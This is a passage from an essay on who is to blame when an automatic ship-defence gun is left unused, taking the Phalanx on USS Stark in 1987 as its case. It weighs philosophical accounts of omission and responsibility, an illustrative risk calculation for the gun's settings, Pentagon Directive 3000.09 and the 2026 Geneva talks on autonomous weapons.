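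Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon committing a war crime and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander sent it into battle but did not decide whom it attacked. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for the deaths, and concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

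A common reply is that a commander who deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argued that the main moral issue is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Neither reply settles every case. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a commander who approves a drone attack on a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then seek out the tanks one by one and their attacks break the laws of war, it is unclear whether he is responsible.

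Even when it fires, the Phalanx of 1987 is a poor example of the responsibility gap, because it doesn't learn. Anyone who understood its fixed tests for a target would know that a friendly aircraft could pass them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That is true of a Phalanx in automatic, but only within a couple of miles of the ship. A captain who selected automatic and lost a friendly jet could hardly claim to be surprised.

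That uncertainty does not arise when the gun is in standby. It selected no targets, and people's acts and omissions had left it unready. The remaining difficulty is deciding how much responsibility each person bears when many contribute to a bad result. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. At least six men on Stark could have done something about the gun: Brindel, Gajan, Moncrief, the ensign, the senior fire control technician and the missing operator.

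### What it takes to blame someone for an omission

Philosophers disagree about the details, but blaming a person for the result of something he did not do usually requires four things:

- He had a duty to do it.
- He knew he was not doing it, or was at fault for not knowing.
- He was able to do it.
- Doing it would have made a difference, or at least might well have.

Responsibility for leaving an automatic weapon off first requires a duty to switch it on. Without this requirement, far too many people would be to blame, including the ship's cooks, who also did not switch the Phalanx to manual but were not expected to.

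The second condition matters most in the Stark case, because several of the men seem not to have known what state the gun was in. Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment that a recent medical journal had shown to be dangerous. He did not know of the danger, but he should have read the journal. He is to blame because of that earlier failure, so a critic has to identify a time when he should have informed himself.

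Brindel clearly had the duty and could have met it with a telephone call, but there is no evidence that he knew the gun was in standby or that its operator had gone. His best opportunity to find out came at about 2045, when he learned that the aircraft was flying an attack profile toward his ship. If he had asked then which weapons were ready, he would have had more than twenty minutes to act on the answer. Ten minutes later he asked the watch about their radar picture, so he was evidently willing to question them. He can fairly be blamed for not asking about the weapons, which is a less serious charge than knowingly leaving his ship undefended.

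The ignorance of Moncrief, the tactical action officer, is harder to excuse because he was in the same room as the empty seat. He may have believed that the gun was in manual, but he could have checked. After he noticed the aircraft's turn at about 2107, he may not have had time to ready the gun. He had enough time before that, so he is to blame mainly for not acting earlier in his watch.

The case against the absent operator is weaker than the case against Moncrief. He had permission to go, and the released findings do not show that he knew an aircraft was coming. If Sharp was right that the gun had been in standby for some time, it was probably in standby while the operator was still at the panel, so his presence alone would not have made it ready. Unless we know why he stayed away so long, it is hard to blame him for much more than leaving without telling Moncrief.

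The senior technician meets the second condition better than any of the others, because he had let the operator leave and so knew the seat was empty. He was busy with a radar, but he could have told Moncrief.

The last condition makes it hard to blame these men for the deaths, because the missiles may have come in through the gun's blind zone. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discussed a similar problem in the 1990s. In their example, a man on a beach sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza thought he was not responsible for failing to save the child, but could be responsible for failing to try. If the Phalanx could not have fired at the missiles while Stark held her course, her officers were in much the same position. Changing the setting alone would not have stopped the missiles,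 but the officers were still at fault for leaving the gun unready. Dereliction, the offence the Navy charged, fits this kind of blame because it required no proof of harm.

The fourth condition would be harder to meet with the kind of weapon that worried Matthias. If a weapon's behaviour is unpredictable, nobody can say with much confidence what it would have done if someone had switched it on. A commander would then be protected from blame for leaving it off, for the same reason that he is protected when it fires.

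### From defending the ship to using automatic mode

The rules of engagement gave Brindel the responsibility to take "all possible measures" to protect his ship. That required him to use automatic mode only if nothing else would do, or if automatic mode was clearly better than the other means. Similarly, a doctor with two suitable drugs for an infection does wrong if she gives neither, but she has no duty to give one rather than the other.

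Stark's officers had several ways to protect the ship, including sending a radio warning, turning, firing chaff, and running the Phalanx gun in manual mode with someone at the panel. They did none of these in time, which is enough to say they failed in their duty.

The duty narrows as the alternatives run out. By 2108 a radio call was nearly useless. A man hurrying to the Phalanx panel then would have had good reason to choose automatic, since he might misread the alarm or hesitate over the order to fire. So there may have been a duty to use automatic mode in the last minute or so, but as a way to make the best of a situation that the watch should have avoided.

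In *Moral Predators* (2010), Bradley Strawser made a more general argument for a duty to use military technology. He argued that commanders should not expose their own people to deadly risks they can avoid without giving anything up, so they must use a remotely piloted aircraft if it can do a job as well as one with a pilot aboard. Jai Galliott objected in 2012 that a very large advantage over an enemy can itself raise moral problems, but this objection hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

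Strawser's own condition is the bigger obstacle to extending his argument to Stark. He was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, whereas automatic mode makes sailors safer by putting friendly pilots at some risk. His principle strongly supports having the Phalanx ready, but it supports automatic mode only if the extra danger to friendly aircraft is acceptably small.

### Comparing the two errors

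A captain choosing between the settings can go wrong in two ways. He can leave the gun off automatic and lose men to a missile, or select automatic and shoot down a friend. A simple calculation helps to show what the choice depends on. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for Stark:

- A successful attack kills 40 sailors.
- The gun stops an attack 40 per cent of the time in automatic, 30 per cent in manual with an alert operator, 5 per cent in manual with a slow one, and never in standby.
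- In automatic, the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft on one harmless flight in 500, killing two people. In the other settings it never does.

If p is the chance that an approaching pilot attacks and s is the chance that the gun stops him, the expected deaths per flight with the gun in manual or standby are p × (1 − s) × 40. With the gun in automatic, they are p × 0.6 × 40, plus (1 − p) × 2/500 for the friendly aircraft. The table gives the expected deaths per 1,000 flights.

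| Chance that the pilot attacks | Standby | Manual, slow operator | Manual, alert operator | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 38 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 380 | 280 | 244 |

When attacks are very rare, automatic mode is the worst choice because the gun kills more friends than the number of sailors it saves. Automatic mode becomes better than manual once the chance of attack passes about 1 in 1,000 with an alert operator, or about 1 in 3,500 with a slow one.

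The operator matters even more when the risk of attack is higher. At a 1 in 100 chance of attack, switching from standby to manual with an alert operator saves 120 lives per 1,000 flights, and switching from manual to automatic saves another 36. With a slow operator, those figures are 20 and 136. Much of the argument between Brindel's defenders and his critics therefore depends on whether the person at the panel can act fast enough in manual mode.

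The chance of attack on 17 May is hard to estimate. None of the 330 Iraqi missions in the previous nine months had struck an American warship. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of trials, gives a very crude estimate of 1 in 332 for the next mission. That may be too high, because the rule tends to overestimate rare events, or too low, because many of those missions probably went nowhere near an American ship. An aircraft that had turned straight toward Stark while flying an attack profile was more dangerous than the average flight. On these numbers, manual with an alert operator was defensible before the turn, but automatic was probably the better setting after it.

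Different assumptions would move the break-even point. If the gun endangered a friend on only one flight in 5,000, automatic mode would beat manual mode with an alert operator once the risk of attack reached about 1 in 10,000. A captain might think that killing a friendly pilot himself is far worse than losing a sailor to someone else's missile. If he gave the pilot's death ten times the weight, the break-even point would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The calculation also slightly understates the risk that manual mode poses to friendly aircraft. The Japanese crew of Yugiri shot one down after an officer gave the order.

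None of these changes makes standby the best setting. Manual mode with any operator is better in every row and, on these assumptions, puts no friendly aircraft at risk. So someone can blame Brindel or Moncrief for leaving the gun in standby while defending hardly any estimates of the danger or of the gun's performance, but blaming them for not using automatic depends on particular estimates of both.

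The operator's absence complicates this a little, because only the automatic setting could have helped with nobody at the panel. But Moncrief did not know the operator was away, so he could have reasonably preferred manual and still been wrong about what it would achieve that night.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons like the Phalanx is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition and belongs to the "operator-supervised" subclass because an operator can stop it. In manual mode, where a person approves each engagement, it is closer to a semi-autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, whether a weapon acts autonomously depends partly on "the choice to let it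 do so".

Three senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before the military can develop or field it. The directive exempts supervised weapons that protect ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, provided they target equipment. This exemption covers the job the Phalanx was built for and makes such a gun easier to acquire, but it does not set rules for when a captain should turn it on.

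The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. No clause covers a decision not to use one, so a captain who left his Phalanx in standby for a whole deployment would not obviously violate the directive.

The directive requires designers to minimise failures, but its glossary explains that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The failures it covers are unintended engagements, in which the weapon hits something its commander did not mean to attack, so a missile that gets through because the gun was off does not count. The nearest thing to a duty to use these weapons is an instruction to the heads of the major commands to include them in mission planning "as appropriate", which is much too vague to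 support a conviction.

Controls must show operators the system's status clearly and make plain which actions are theirs, a requirement that would have been useful on Stark. If the officers really believed the gun was in manual, a prominent display of its setting might have corrected them, or at least left them with no excuse for the mistake.

Critics of the directive mostly worry about weapons that fire wrongly. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to concerns including accountability. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a hurried revision might reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force.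 The deadline passed in early September, but no published replacement is known, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

Two other American documents from 2026 put more weight on the danger of not acting. Revised targeting doctrine from April suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This is a prediction about the armed forces' needs and places no duty on an individual ship's captain.

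The other is a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. The memorandum comes closer than the directive to making people answer for leaving a defence unused. But it is about approvals, and the Pentagon said it did not change the rules for operating the weapons. If a similar rule had applied to the Phalanx in 1987, an admiral who refused to let Brindel use automatic mode would have had to sign an explanation, but a watch that never thought about the gun would not.

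### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the experts in these talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This description seems to cover what a Phalanx can do.

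Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, said some participants want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, according to ThePrint. Existing humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. To address this, the draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control" over such weapons. A UN transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 and left open whether the eventual rules would be binding.

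The treaty's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the outcome, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would probably not cover a gun that shoots at missiles, but the restrictions might affect when a captain could leave it in automatic mode.

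The talks are unlikely to create a duty to switch a weapon on, because the convention exists to prohibit and restrict weapons. Humanitarian law requires armed forces to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but a captain's duty to protect his own sailors comes from his navy's regulations and orders.

A future instrument could still give a captain like Brindel a better excuse. If "human judgment and control" came to mean that a person must approve every shot, a captain who kept his Phalanx in manual would be obeying the law. Turkey rejected that reading when the experts finished their work. According to another UN transcript, its delegate said the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. On Turkey's reading, the captain could choose either setting but would have to defend his choice on the facts. Neither reading would excuse leaving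 the gun in standby with nobody at the panel.
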